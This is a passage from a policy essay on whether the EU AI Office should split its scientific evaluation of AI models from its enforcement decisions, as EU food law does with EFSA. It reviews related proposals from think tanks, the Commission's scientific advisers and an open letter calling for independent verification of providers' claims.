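Two of the six come fairly close, though neither is about AI models. In 2019 a German expert commission suggested an EU agency that would gather and analyse information about digital markets but have no power to enforce. In 2020 the Robert Schuman Foundation, a French think tank, proposed leaving merger investigations with the Commission and giving the decision to an independent body. That would separate investigation from decision, but the independent body would make the decision, whereas EFSA does the assessment.

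Zenner and Koomen reject the German idea because they think the EU has enough information about digital companies but fails to act on it. This may be true of online platforms, but a large part of the problem for AI models is missing information, especially about loss of control.

The Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group want a different kind of independence. Their joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, calls for Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them. A separate agency would meet that demand, but so would a larger safety unit inside the AI Office.

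An open letter to EU leaders the same month makes a similar request. Uuk reports that its signatories include the research group The Future Society, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They point out that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those claims, such as those about test results and computing power. They also urge the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market, so they are asking it to do more rather than to hand over any of its role.

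The AI Office has also been working on independence from providers. It has published the European Commission report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which covers its summer workshop on external evaluators.

Few people ask for the split, perhaps because critics have other priorities. Those who distrust the Commission mostly fear that it will give in to American trade threats, and they want to take the decision away from it. Those who distrust the companies want more testing and care less about who employs the testers. Splitting the office's scientists from its decision-makers would matter most if managers suppressed or softened an inconvenient finding, and no such case is publicly known. The EU separated risk assessment from risk management in food law only after the BSE and dioxin crises, whereas the AI Office has had its enforcement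 powers for four months.
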